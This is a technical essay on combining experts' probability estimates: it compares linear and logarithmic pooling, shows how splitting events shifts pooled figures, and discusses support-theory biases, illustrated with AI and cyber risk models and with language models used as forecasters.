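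An analyst who asks the same panel for an annual risk every January and weights the experts equally will get 5.05% each time if neither expert changes their estimate. Over ten years this compounds to the 40% figure. To stay consistent with the first year's pool, the analyst would have to shift weight toward the second expert after each safe year.

Forecasters have argued about which single annual figure should represent such a panel. One approach is to convert each expert's estimate into the quantity that matters for the decision, then average the results. If that quantity is how long the institution lasts, Expert 1's figure implies an average lifetime of 10 years and Expert 2's implies 1,000 years. These average 505 years, which corresponds to a constant annual risk of 0.198%, the harmonic mean of the experts' figures.

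| What the constant annual risk has to reproduce | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Pooled risk in the first year | 5.05% |
| Pooled risk over 10 years | 3.9% |
| Pooled risk over 100 years | 0.79% |
| Pooled average lifetime | 0.198% |

All four figures come from the same linear pool. The panel's pooled opinion gives the institution a 5% chance of failing within a year and an average lifetime of 500 years, but no constant annual risk would produce both.

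The objection to this approach is that reducing each expert's opinion to an average lifetime discards information, so the analyst should pool the full distributions first. The two procedures give the same average lifetime for a linear pool, because the mean of a mixture is the average of the means, but they can differ greatly for a logarithmic pool. Pooling the experts' distributions logarithmically over every possible year of failure gives a constant annual risk of 5.2% and an average lifetime of only 19 years.

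This logarithmic pool also depends heavily on the partition. With two cells, failure within ten years or not, the pooled probability of failure within that time is 12.1%. Listing each of the ten years separately lowers this to 11.9%. Also listing each later year separately raises it to 41.2%. The shift formula accounts for the jump. If failure comes within ten years, the experts have similar views about which year it would be, with an affinity of 0.99. If it comes later, one expects it within another decade or so and the other expects it to take centuries, so their affinity is only 0.19.

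### A different average for each kind of split

Each way of combining nodes has an average that gives the same result whether the nodes are split or merged. It is the arithmetic mean for exclusive pathways and the geometric mean of the probabilities, without rescaling, for sequential steps. In the attempted-attack example, the geometric means are 40% for an attempt and 24.5% for success. Their product is 9.8%, which is also the geometric mean of the experts' totals of 8% and 12%.

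When any one of several independent pathways or years is enough to cause the harm, taking the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities that the harm does *not* happen gives the same result whether we pool before or after combining the pathways or years. The two experts give the institution a 90% and a 99.9% chance of surviving each year, with a geometric mean of 94.8%. Over ten years this compounds to 58.8%, which is also the geometric mean of their ten-year survival probabilities.

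None of the three averages works for the other kinds of split. The geometric mean of odds doesn't work for any kind of split. In the attempted-attack example, it gives 9.8% when the probabilities are pooled for the whole attack and 14.5% when they are pooled step by step. A realistic risk model combines sequences, alternatives and repeated periods, so the analyst can't make it consistent by choosing a better average for the nodes.

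### How SaferAI samples its experts

SaferAI's models join their nodes with three kinds of gate. At an AND gate, every part has to succeed, and the model multiplies their probabilities. For example, an intruder must get into the target's systems and also run malicious code there. At an OR gate, any one part is enough and the attacker can try them all, such as deceiving an employee and exploiting a flaw in internet-facing software. The model treats these parts as independent and uses the formula for overlapping pathways.

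The routes at a CHOICE gate are exclusive, because the attacker can try only one, yet averaging each node can still go wrong there. If c is the probability that the attacker picks the first route, and p and q are the two routes' chances of success, the total is

c × p + (1 − c) × q

Suppose one expert gives c, p and q the values 90%, 20% and 70%, and another gives them 10%, 60% and 30%. The experts' totals are 25% and 33%, which average 29%. Averaging each node first gives 45%, because the averaged values no longer reflect both experts' expectation that the attacker will pick the route less likely to succeed. A linear pool avoids this discrepancy only if the analyst averages the probability that the attacker both picks a route and succeeds on it.

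Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by using only one expert's estimates in each run of the model. Each expert gives a best guess and a range for every node, and the team fits a probability distribution to them. Each run picks an expert at random, with equal probability, and draws a value for every node from that expert's distributions. The team says it uses one expert per run to capture the uncertainty in correlated estimates.

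This procedure is a linear pool of whole models. Each of the n experts supplies about 1/n of the runs, so the share of runs in which the expected damage exceeds, say, $1 billion is the average of the shares that the experts would produce separately, and the overall mean is the average of their means. In the attempted-attack example, half the runs would give 8% and half 12%, with a mean of 10%.

Picking a new expert at every node would produce four combinations instead of two.

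| Attempt from | Success from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Expert 1 | 8% |
| Expert 1 | Expert 2 | 48% |
| Expert 2 | Expert 1 | 2% |
| Expert 2 | Expert 2 | 12% |

The mean of the four is 17.5%, the same as the product of the averaged nodes. Most of it comes from the 48%, which combines one expert's view of attackers' intentions with the other's view of their abilities, though neither expert holds both views.

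Sampling whole experts protects the total, but not calculations based on the node averages. Multiplying the published node averages may not give the published total. The same problem affects the cyber study's breakdown of which factors drive the rise in risk, because Murray and colleagues compare each factor's average with and without AI assistance. Suppose that, without AI, both experts put an attempt at 50% and success at 10%, and that with AI they give the figures in the first example. The pooled risk doubles, from 5% to 10%, but the average chance of an attempt stays at 50% and the average chance of success rises 3.5-fold, from 10% to 35%.

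The protection also disappears if the analyst averages the experts' estimates before running the simulation. Murray and colleagues describe using language models as experts and taking the arithmetic mean of five simulated specialists' estimates for a node. Feeding such means into the gates would again give a different result from running each expert's model separately and averaging the outputs.

The method requires every expert to estimate every disputed node, and Murray and colleagues keep the same group throughout for a given model. To save effort, they don't ask about steps that already have at least an 85% chance of success without AI. Every expert's model uses the same figures for those steps, so leaving them out of the survey can't cause a gap. But if an analyst sent the technical nodes to security specialists and the nodes about motives to criminologists, no expert would have estimated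 a whole model that could be sampled. The analyst would have to combine answers from different people, and the total would depend on an assumption about how the two groups' opinions are related.

The sampling also doesn't correct errors within a single expert's model, such as answers that change when the analyst splits a question. One expert's uncertainty about different nodes can be linked, just as different experts' opinions can. Suppose an expert thinks attackers are equally likely to be skilled, with a 90% chance of success at each of two steps, or unskilled, with a 10% chance at each. The average for each step is 50%, so drawing the two steps separately gives an average probability of 25% that both succeed. The expert's actual probability that both succeed is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%.

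A modeler can represent this by adding a node for skill that affects both steps. Murray and colleagues allow for such nodes, but they kept their cyber models simple and acknowledge that some links are missing. For example, the models don't include the possibility that more people might attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed.

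## Whether the shift is an error or a use of information

The argument that the shift is an error starts from the fact that splitting an event into finer cells doesn't change any consistent expert's probability for the event. On this view, how an expert divides that probability among the cells is irrelevant to whether the event will happen, so the pooled probability should be the same before and after the split, as the marginalization property requires.

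Most people would agree that irrelevant details should make no difference, but they disagree about whether these details are irrelevant. Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli argue in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* that they sometimes aren't, and credit the point to a 1985 paper by Dennis Lindley. An analyst can add up an expert's probabilities for the fine cells to get the totals, but usually can't recover those probabilities from the totals. The detailed report therefore contains more information, and an analyst who has it may rightly give a different answer.

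Details can be relevant to the total in at least two ways, by showing how far to trust an expert or what evidence the expert has seen.

### Two professors on Nixon's residence

Kyburg and Pittarelli's example is about trust. Mr. X isn't sure whether former US president Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, so he calls two political science professors he doesn't know. He suspects that many professors are eccentric, so he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. He plans to disregard anyone who gives this a positive probability.

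| | Human, New Jersey | Human, California | Extraterrestrial, New Jersey | Extraterrestrial, California | New Jersey in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor P | 85% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Professor Q | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

If Mr. X had asked only about residence, he would have had no reason to prefer either professor, and a linear pool with equal weights would have given New Jersey 87.5%. Having seen the full answers, he gives Professor P all the weight, so New Jersey gets 85%. The gap is small only because the professors agree about where Nixon lives. If Professor Q had given New Jersey 20%, the two results would have been 52.5% and 85%.

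Kyburg and Pittarelli conclude that a rule with the marginalization property must sometimes waste information of this kind. They concede that people who believe in extraterrestrials on Earth may reliably track the celebrities they suspect. Their reliability would also be a reason to adjust the weights, but in Professor Q's favor.

The example counts against both fixed weights and the marginalization property if the property has to hold for the analyst's response to every possible set of reports. By McConway's theorem, a rule that has this property and zero preservation must use the same weights whatever the experts say, and Mr. X has a good reason to vary the weights with what they say.

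Mr. X can still meet a weaker requirement, that his probabilities stay consistent across levels of detail once he has read all the answers and settled on his weights. He knows what Professor Q thinks about Nixon whether he looks at the whole table or only at the totals for each state, so Professor P keeps all the weight and New Jersey gets 85% either way. He would say 87.5% only if he had never asked the extra question. The two figures differ because of what he knows, not because of which partition he uses.

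So the example supports choosing the weights in light of everything the analyst knows about the experts. It does not support the logarithmic pool, which cannot assign probabilities to the four cells because one of the professors gives each cell zero, making every geometric mean zero. On residence alone, the logarithmic pool with equal weights for Professors P and Q gives New Jersey a probability of 87.7%.

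Mennen's defense of averaging depends on the same point about trust. Mennen argues in *Average probabilities, not log odds* that averaging is reasonable if one expert has taken all the available information into account, the others add nothing useful, and the analyst has no idea which expert is the good one, even after seeing their probabilities. The details are irrelevant in that situation because the right probability is the good expert's total, and the details don't help the analyst identify that expert. The extraterrestrial question matters because the experts' answers to it do help the analyst tell which expert to trust.

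Less unusual forecasts can also hint at which experts know more. A commenter on Mennen's post simulated experts who observe the same developing situation, in which the probability of an event starts at 50% and drifts up or down over time. Each expert looks once, at a random moment. The most recent forecast is the best, but nobody knows which one that is. Extreme forecasts tend to come from later looks, so they are more likely to be well informed. Averaging log odds gives extreme forecasts more influence, and it beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

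### Two coin tosses

Details can also reveal what an expert has seen. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who both think that two coin tosses will probably match. Both people assign probabilities of one-third each to two heads (HH) and two tails (TT), and one-sixth each to heads then tails (HT) and tails then heads (TH). One person then sees the first toss land heads and the other sees the second land tails, so between them they know the result is HT.

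| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting probabilities | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Person who saw heads on the first toss | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who saw tails on the second toss | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Linear pool | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The logarithmic pool gives exactly the right probabilities. The linear pool gives two-thirds of the probability to HH and TT, even though one person has ruled out HH and the other has ruled out TT.

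Now suppose the analyst merges the cells into "HT" and "not HT". Both people give HT a probability of one-third, so both pools do too. The linear pool is wrong at both levels of detail, while the logarithmic pool is right with four cells and wrong with two. The shift formula gives the same result. If the outcome is not HT, one person is sure it is HH and the other is sure it is TT, so the affinity of their opinions outside HT is zero. Dividing by that affinity makes the odds of HT infinite.

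This is the same veto that reduced the probability of serious harm to zero when each AI expert was sure of a different pathway. It works here because each zero is based on something a person saw, and that justification is missing when a zero reflects only a strong opinion.

### When logarithmic pooling matches Bayes' rule

The coin example is an instance of a general result. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, consider a group whose members start with the same probability distribution over possible states. Each member learns for certain that the true state lies in some set, updates on this, and announces a complete new distribution. A Bayesian who hears all the announcements, and knows what each member might have learned, would update the shared starting distribution on everything the group has learned. Baccelli and Stewart prove that, for groups of this kind,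 a pooling rule always gives this answer if and only if it coincides with the logarithmic pool.

The algebra is short. Let p be the shared starting distribution and let E₁ to Eₙ be the sets that the members learned. If a state s belongs to all these sets, the first member's new probability for s is p(s)/p(E₁), and so on for the others. The weights sum to one, so the weighted geometric mean is

G(s) = p(s) / [p(E₁)^w₁ × … × p(Eₙ)^wₙ]

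The denominator is the same for every state that nobody has ruled out, so rescaling keeps these states in their original proportions, as Bayes' rule requires. Every other state gets a zero from at least one member, which makes its pooled probability zero.

The weights don't affect the result, as long as none is zero and they sum to one, so an analyst still gets the right answer even if the best-informed member has the smallest weight.

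Baccelli and Stewart prove that a linear pool with positive weights, by contrast, matches the Bayesian answer only if all the members learned the same thing. Otherwise it leaves some probability on a state that a member has ruled out. They credit Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) with an earlier theorem for members who announce only their probabilities for a single event. In that case too, a linear pool can match Bayes' rule only if the members are certain to announce the same number. For example, if one member announces zero, a Bayesian who trusts that the member started from the same distribution and learned something true must also assign the event zero probability, but an average stays above zero unless everyone else announces zero too.

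These theorems don't justify the logarithmic pool's 13% for the two AI experts, because they don't apply to the experts' table. Two people who start with the same distribution and rule out none of the cells will still have the same distribution afterwards, but the AI experts rule nothing out and disagree. Baccelli and Stewart give a similar example, in which the logarithmic pool moves a probability that two people agree on from 25% to 26.1%. They point out that such a shift can't occur when everyone starts from a common distribution and learns in the way they describe. Under their assumptions, when the logarithmic pool gives a probability outside the range of the members' opinions, it is because the group as a whole has more information than any one member.

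Pettigrew and Weisberg doubt that the result favors logarithmic pooling even where it applies, because other rules give the same answers there. One is the harmonic pool, which replaces the geometric mean of two probabilities p and q with pq/(p + q) and then rescales. Another starts with one person's own distribution, removes any cell the other person has ruled out, and rescales what is left. Both rules give HT a probability of one in the coin example, but they give different answers from the logarithmic pool when the experts rule nothing out.

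| Rule, applied to the AI experts' three cells | Pooled probability of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Keep one expert's figures, minus the cells that the other rules out | 20% |
| Logarithmic pool | 13.0% |
| Harmonic pool | 8.3% |

All three rules handle every case in Baccelli and Stewart's theorem correctly, so an analyst can't use the theorem to choose among these three figures.

Pettigrew and Weisberg also consider two people who start from different distributions. If both update and the analyst then pools logarithmically, the result is the same as pooling their starting distributions and updating the pool on all the evidence. But someone consulting a colleague may want to take only the colleague's evidence and interpret it from their own starting point. The logarithmic pool doesn't do this, but the rule that removes cells does, provided the colleague initially gave every cell a positive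 probability.

Their last objection is practical. To use the logarithmic pool on sequences of tosses, the analyst needs each person's probability for every possible sequence. If a person initially gave every sequence a nonzero probability, the analyst can tell from these figures which sequences that person's evidence excludes. It would be easier to ask each person what they saw and update on that.

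### Mennen's argument from expected evidence

Baccelli and Stewart show that a logarithmic pool can be a Bayesian response to detailed reports. Mennen shows, in a reply to the commenters, that the coarser pool cannot also be a Bayesian response to coarser reports, so defenders of logarithmic pooling cannot explain the shift between the two pools as simply the effect of learning more.

Before learning something, a Bayesian can list the probabilities that they might hold afterwards. The average of these, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal their present probability. If D₁ to Dₖ are the possible details of the experts' reports, then

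P(A) = P(D₁) × P(A | D₁) + … + P(Dₖ) × P(A | Dₖ)

This principle is called conservation of expected evidence. A Bayesian can expect their probability for A to change, but the expected change is zero. If some details would raise the probability, others must be able to lower it.

A logarithmic pool doesn't behave this way, because splitting only the complement of an event never lowers the event's pooled probability, and raises it if the experts disagree about the proportions of the split. Suppose an analyst pools the experts' probabilities for the event and its complement logarithmically, then learns how each expert divides the complement and pools again on the finer partition. The second answer is never below the first, so its expected value can equal the first answer only if the analyst was already certain that the experts would agree on the proportions. An analyst who thought they might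 disagree can't have reached both answers by Bayesian updating. Mennen made this argument about averaged log odds rescaled to sum to 100%, but it applies equally to the logarithmic pool.

A variation on the coin example shows what a Bayesian would do instead. Suppose the analyst doesn't know which toss each person watched, and thinks each was equally likely to have watched either toss, independently of the other person. Both people report that HT has a probability of one-third. A person who watched the first toss gives this figure after seeing heads, and a person who watched the second gives it after seeing tails. So either they both watched the same toss, or they watched different tosses and the result is certainly HT. The analyst could tell which from their full reports.

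| What the full reports would show | Chance of this, given that both said 1/3 | Correct probability of HT | Logarithmic pool on four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both watched the same toss | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| They watched different tosses | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Given only the totals, the correct probability of HT is one-half. Learning the details raises it to one or lowers it to one-third. Lindley defends this kind of shift in his objection, and it is a legitimate use of information. The four-cell logarithmic pool gives the correct probability in both detailed cases. The two-cell pool gives one-third, which is too low because it doesn't allow for the chance that the two people have seen different things.

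An analyst who bets according to both pools will lose money to anyone who notices that they differ. Suppose the analyst will buy or sell, at the current pooled probability, a ticket that pays $100 if the result is HT. A trader buys it for $33.33 when only the totals are available and sells it back once the details are available. Three times in four the price hasn't changed, and the trader breaks even. Otherwise the price has risen to $100, and the trader makes $66.67. The trader never loses and doesn't need to know anything about the coin.

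Splitting both an event and its complement can move a logarithmic pool in either direction, so the argument doesn't apply directly to such a split. But an analyst can reach the same partition in two steps, splitting the complement first and then the event, and the argument applies to each step. An analyst who uses the logarithmic pool at both steps will therefore violate the principle in the process.

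A linear pool with fixed weights always passes this test, because its probability for the event doesn't change when the details arrive. But this isn't a Bayesian response, since in the coin example the probability stays at one-third even when the full reports show that the result must be HT. Someone who takes Lindley's point seriously should want a probability that sometimes rises and sometimes falls as the details come in. Neither pool provides this, because the linear pool's probability never moves and the logarithmic pool's moves in a direction the analyst can predict.

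The case of the two AI experts is even simpler because the analyst has their whole table from the start, so nobody learns anything between calculating 20% from two cells and 13% from three. Lindley's point could justify preferring one of these figures, or a third, because that figure makes better use of the table, but it can't justify both.

### Choosing one privileged partition

A defender of logarithmic pooling can accept all this and pool on only one partition. The analyst then adds up the pooled probabilities of cells to get those of larger events, and never applies the logarithmic pool to coarser reports. This avoids Mennen's objection, because the conflict arises only when someone uses the pool at two levels. Baccelli and Stewart take this view in a footnote. They observe that if people report only on an event and its opposite, the results are consistent across different events only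 if the analyst breaks the reports down to the finest partition.

The difficulty is finding the right partition. In another of Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples, a coin may be biased to any degree, and two people start out considering every bias equally likely. One sees 9 heads in 10 tosses, and the other sees 5 heads in 10 different tosses. Anyone who knew about all 20 tosses, 14 of them heads, would give the next toss a 15/22 chance of landing heads, or 68.2%.

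| What the analyst pools logarithmically | Probability that the next toss lands heads |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of every possible sequence of tosses | 68.2% |
| Probabilities of every possible bias | 66.7% |
| Probabilities of heads and tails on the next toss | 69.1% |

Only the pool on sequences is correct. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that pooling on biases gives the same result as updating on the average of the two samples, here 7 heads in 10 tosses. That average has the right proportion of heads but counts only half the evidence. They also prove that, for samples of equal size and a wide range of starting distributions, pooling on biases gives the same prediction for the next toss as a linear pool of the two people's predictions. Here, 10/12 and 6/12 average to 8/12, or 66.7%. The same people and the same evidence thus produce three different logarithmic pools.

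The pool on sequences succeeds because its cells describe what each person has observed. The cells in a risk model instead describe ways a harm could happen, such as who attacks, what they attack and how. Dividing misuse further by target or method adds cells, but none describes the incidents, test results or arguments behind an expert's opinion. So a finer risk model isn't necessarily closer to the partition on which the logarithmic pool would be correct. And if the analyst could list what each expert had observed, Pettigrew and Weisberg's practical objection would apply, since it would be simpler to ask the experts for their evidence.

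The analyst also cannot simply keep splitting events until the list is complete, because refinement has no natural stopping point and the choice of where to stop could determine the answer. *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* points out that experts often think about the same problem in quite different ways, and warns that forcing them to use the same list could make their probabilities less informative.

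An analyst committed to a privileged partition also has a problem whenever the experts report only totals, because the analyst can no longer use the two-cell logarithmic pool. The analyst would have to average over every set of details the experts might have had in mind, as in the calculation that gave HT a probability of one-half. That requires opinions about how the experts arrived at their figures, and people often use a pooling formula because they don't have such opinions.

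### Evidence about a merged event

Merging events complicates updating on evidence even for one person, a problem Jaime Sevilla calls a Bayesian aggregation paradox. Evidence multiplies the odds of each possibility by a factor that reflects how probable the evidence is if that possibility is true. For a merged event, the factor is an average of the factors for its parts, weighted by how likely each part is given the event. Two people who agree on the factor for every part can therefore disagree on the factor for the merged event if they weight the parts differently.

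Suppose investigators report a finding that is three times as likely in a year with a misuse harm as in a harmless year, and one-third as likely in a year with a loss-of-control harm as in a harmless year. Both AI experts accept these factors. Expert 1 divides serious harm 90–10 in favor of misuse, so the factor for serious harm as a whole is

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 2.73

Expert 2 divides it 10–90, so the factor is

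0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.6

Expert 1's probability of serious harm rises from 20% to 40.6%, while Expert 2's falls from 20% to 13.0%. Although the experts started with the same total probability and agree about every pathway, the finding gives Expert 1 strong evidence for serious harm and Expert 2 moderate evidence against it. No single number could therefore measure, for both experts, how strongly the finding bears on serious harm.

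This limits the logarithmic pool's main theoretical attraction, which is that updating and pooling give the same result in either order. This property, called external Bayesianity, requires the experts to agree on the factor for each cell. The AI experts agree on the factors for misuse, loss of control and no serious harm, but not on the factor for serious harm as a whole.

| | Update each expert, then pool | Pool, then update |
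|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, three cells | 20% | 20% |
| Logarithmic pool, two cells | 24.3% | No agreed factor |
| Linear pool | 26.8% | 29.4% |

On three cells, the logarithmic pool rises from 13.0% to 20% whether the analyst pools or updates first. On two cells, an analyst who pools first has 20% for serious harm and no agreed way to update it. Assuming that the pathways are equally likely would multiply the odds by 1.67 and give 29.4%, but neither expert divides the harm evenly. External Bayesianity therefore favors logarithmic pools only on partitions fine enough for the experts to agree on what the evidence means. In a risk model, new evidence can always expose a further disagreement inside a cell.

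An analyst can't avoid the choice by finding a rule with every attractive property. With three or more cells, only a dictatorship satisfies external Bayesianity, the marginalization property and zero preservation together. Genest calls such a consensus "generally unacceptable". Elkin and Pettigrew similarly hold that no one pooling strategy works for every occasion.

If the analyst updates the pool itself, giving up external Bayesianity does less damage than it might seem to. Updating moves weight toward the expert who better predicted what happened, as it did with the institution that survived year after year. In the example, Expert 1 thought the finding about one and a half times as likely as Expert 2 did, so Expert 1's weight rises from 50% to 59% and the linear pool gives 29.4%. Averaging the experts' new figures equally instead gives 26.8%.

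## Experts whose own numbers change when an event is split

Experts often give inconsistent probabilities. Many people give an event a higher total probability when an analyst lists its parts, so a risk estimate can rise before any pooling. Suppose two experts each put serious harm at 20%, but when asked separately about its two parts, misuse and loss of control, each gives figures that add up to 30%. A linear pool then gives 20% or 30%, depending on which question the analyst asked. The marginalization property can't prevent this because it only constrains how the experts' numbers are pooled.

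### Pruned fault trees

In a classic 1978 experiment, described in *Fault Trees* (reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. It had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch. Other participants saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes still existed, so their share should have moved to "all other problems".

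| Share given to "all other problems" | Full tree | Pruned tree | Pruned tree, if the missing causes had moved there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Car mechanics | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Even the mechanics gave the catch-all branch less than half the probability it should have had, and most of the missing share went to the remaining branches. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch received more total probability when they presented it as two branches, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects. For a risk model, this suggests that giving a pathway its own node affects its estimated probability more than describing it at length.

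In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people don't fully adjust for branches missing from a fault tree: that they don't think of causes they can't see, that they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and that they trust the tree to be complete. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches.

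### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

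Listing the parts of an event can increase its support by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked or making possibilities more vivid. If serious harm has a support of 1 and no serious harm has a support of 4, the judged probability of harm is 20%. If naming misuse and loss of control raises the support for harm to 1.7, the probability rises to about 30%.

In one of their experiments, students judged the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The experiment split "natural causes" into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and "unnatural causes" into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

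| | Judged as a whole | Sum of the judged parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Splitting raised the totals for both natural and unnatural causes. The total for natural causes moved closer to the truth, but the total for unnatural causes moved further from it, so an analyst can't assume that the more detailed estimate is more accurate.

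Participants might have taken the researchers' list as a hint about which causes were important. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A random digit gives no such hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997). They distinguished between naming the parts within one question and asking about each part separately. Someone who hears "a serious harm from misuse or loss of control" may mentally merge the two back into "a serious harm", or start from one pathway and add too little for the other. The revised theory therefore says that

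s(serious harm) ≤ s(misuse or loss of control) ≤ s(misuse) + s(loss of control)

A risk model with a node for each pathway uses separate questions, which is the form that can raise the total most.

### The pull toward equal shares

Another influence is a bias toward equal probabilities, which Craig Fox and Robert Clemen describe in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every listed category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Across five studies, they found this bias both for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading decision analysts showed it too. Fox and Clemen also argue that earlier explanations of the fault-tree results can't fully account for this bias.

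*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgment as a mixture of a person's support for an event and an equal share. In a simple version with m cells and a pull of strength k, the judged probability of a cell is

(1 − k) × belief + k × 1/m

Suppose an expert believes the probability of serious harm is 20%, and k, the pull toward equal shares, is 0.2. The expert says 26% when the two cells are harm and no harm, and 29% in total when harm is split in two. An analyst who mixes the experts' opinions with an equal-shares distribution gets the same shift, but here the shift occurs before the expert answers. When harm is rare, a much weaker pull can change the answer substantially. With a belief of 0.1% and a k of only 0.01, the expert would say 0.6% for harm as a single cell and 1.0% in total if it were split into ten pathways.

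The wording of a question can suggest a partition without listing its cells. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven. In a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job candidate's chances. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested one possibility per candidate. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 participants. They call the replication mostly successful, but the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support for the effect in one of the judgment questions or in the study where people chose between options instead of stating probabilities.

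According to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the lower and upper probabilities that novices give also depend on how events are split, so asking for a range instead of a single probability doesn't solve the problem.

A third account, *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, concerns separate yes-or-no questions. It proposes that people answer each question by mentally sampling a few cases, and that a starting assumption pulls the answer toward 50%. When a harm is split into M mutually exclusive pathways, the sum of the answers for the pathways exceeds the answer for the whole by M − 1 times a fixed amount. That amount is 4.5 percentage points if people draw ten mental samples and the starting assumption counts as much as one more sample. For a 20% harm made up of pathways of 18% and 2%, an expert would then say 22.7% for the whole, but 20.9% and 6.4% for the pathways,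 a total of 27.3%.

### When listing the parts doesn't raise the total

In some experiments, the judged probability did not rise, or even fell. Wisniewski and colleagues compared broad descriptions with descriptions that named an example, and found no evidence that naming examples raised the judged probability. Naming unrepresentative examples lowered it. By the same logic, an analyst who illustrates "misuse" with an obscure kind of attack might make misuse seem less likely.

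Support theory also predicts that the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite will add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% and extended the theory to allow for them.

People can also underestimate a total when somebody else supplies the probabilities of the parts. In an experiment in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, participants who saw several component probabilities judged the overall outcome less likely than those who saw a single figure. The effect was strong among people who didn't mention the total when explaining their answers, and absent among those who did. Showing experts the sum of their pathway figures may therefore affect their judgments when they review a model.

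The effect varies in size and direction, so no standard discount will correct it. The analyst has to measure it in each panel.

### Two effects that can hide each other

Suppose both AI experts put serious harm at 20% when asked about it as a whole. When asked about each pathway separately, Expert 1 gives 27% to misuse and 3% to loss of control, and Expert 2 gives the reverse. Both now give 70% to no serious harm, so each set of answers adds up to 100%.

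| | Misuse | Loss of control | No serious harm | Any serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either expert, asked about the whole | – | – | 80% | 20% |
| Expert 1, asked about the pathways | 27% | 3% | 70% | 30% |
| Expert 2, asked about the pathways | 3% | 27% | 70% | 30% |
| Linear pool of the pathway answers | 15% | 15% | 70% | 30% |
| Logarithmic pool of the pathway answers | 10.2% | 10.2% | 79.5% | 20.5% |

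Splitting the harm multiplied each expert's odds of it by 1.71, and the disagreement about pathways then multiplied the pooled odds by 0.6. These two effects nearly cancel, so logarithmic pooling gives 20% with the coarse model and 20.5% with the fine one. An analyst who compared only those two results might conclude that the level of detail hardly matters.

The cancellation is partly a coincidence of the numbers. If the list had mainly raised the smaller pathway, so that one expert gave the two pathways 22% and 8% and the other gave them 8% and 22%, the logarithmic pool would have been 27.5%. But the two effects tend to oppose each other. Support theory predicts that listing kinds of harm raises the judged probability of harm, and that listing kinds of harmless year lowers it. Splitting either outcome moves a logarithmic pool in the opposite direction, unless the experts agree on how that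 outcome's probability divides among its parts.

To separate the effects, the analyst can compare each expert's own sum over the pathways with that expert's estimate for the whole. If the two match for every expert, any shift in the pooled figure comes from the pooling rule. If they don't, pooling the experts' own sums gives the missing intermediate figure:

| What the analyst pools logarithmically | Pooled probability of serious harm |
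|---|---|
| Each expert's estimate for the whole | 20% |
| Each expert's own sum over the pathways | 30% |
| Each expert's separate pathway figures | 20.5% |

The experts' own judgments raise the figure from 20% to 30%, and pooling then lowers it to 20.5%. With a linear pool, the 30% and 20.5% figures would be equal, so the whole shift would be the weighted average of the experts' gaps. The analyst should still check each expert's gap, because one expert's excess can offset another's shortfall.

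The test works only if the answers are reasonably independent. An expert who has just said 20% for serious harm can easily choose pathway figures that add up to 20%. Asking the questions weeks apart reduces this problem, but the expert may learn something in between. Giving the two versions to different halves of the panel avoids both problems, but it doesn't reveal any individual's gap. In a panel of nine, the two halves may also differ by chance. A gap also doesn't show which figure is wrong, because the expert may have forgotten a pathway when judging the whole or assigned too high a probability to each listed pathway.

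### Language models as forecasters

The test is easier to run on language models, because an analyst can ask each question in a new conversation that doesn't include the earlier answers. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), found that the models' probability judgments can be inconsistent in ways that resemble people's.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a check that covers overlapping pathways as well as exclusive ones. For any two events, the forecasts should satisfy

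P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B)

For exclusive pathways the last term is zero, and this becomes the comparison between an expert's sum and the estimate for the whole.

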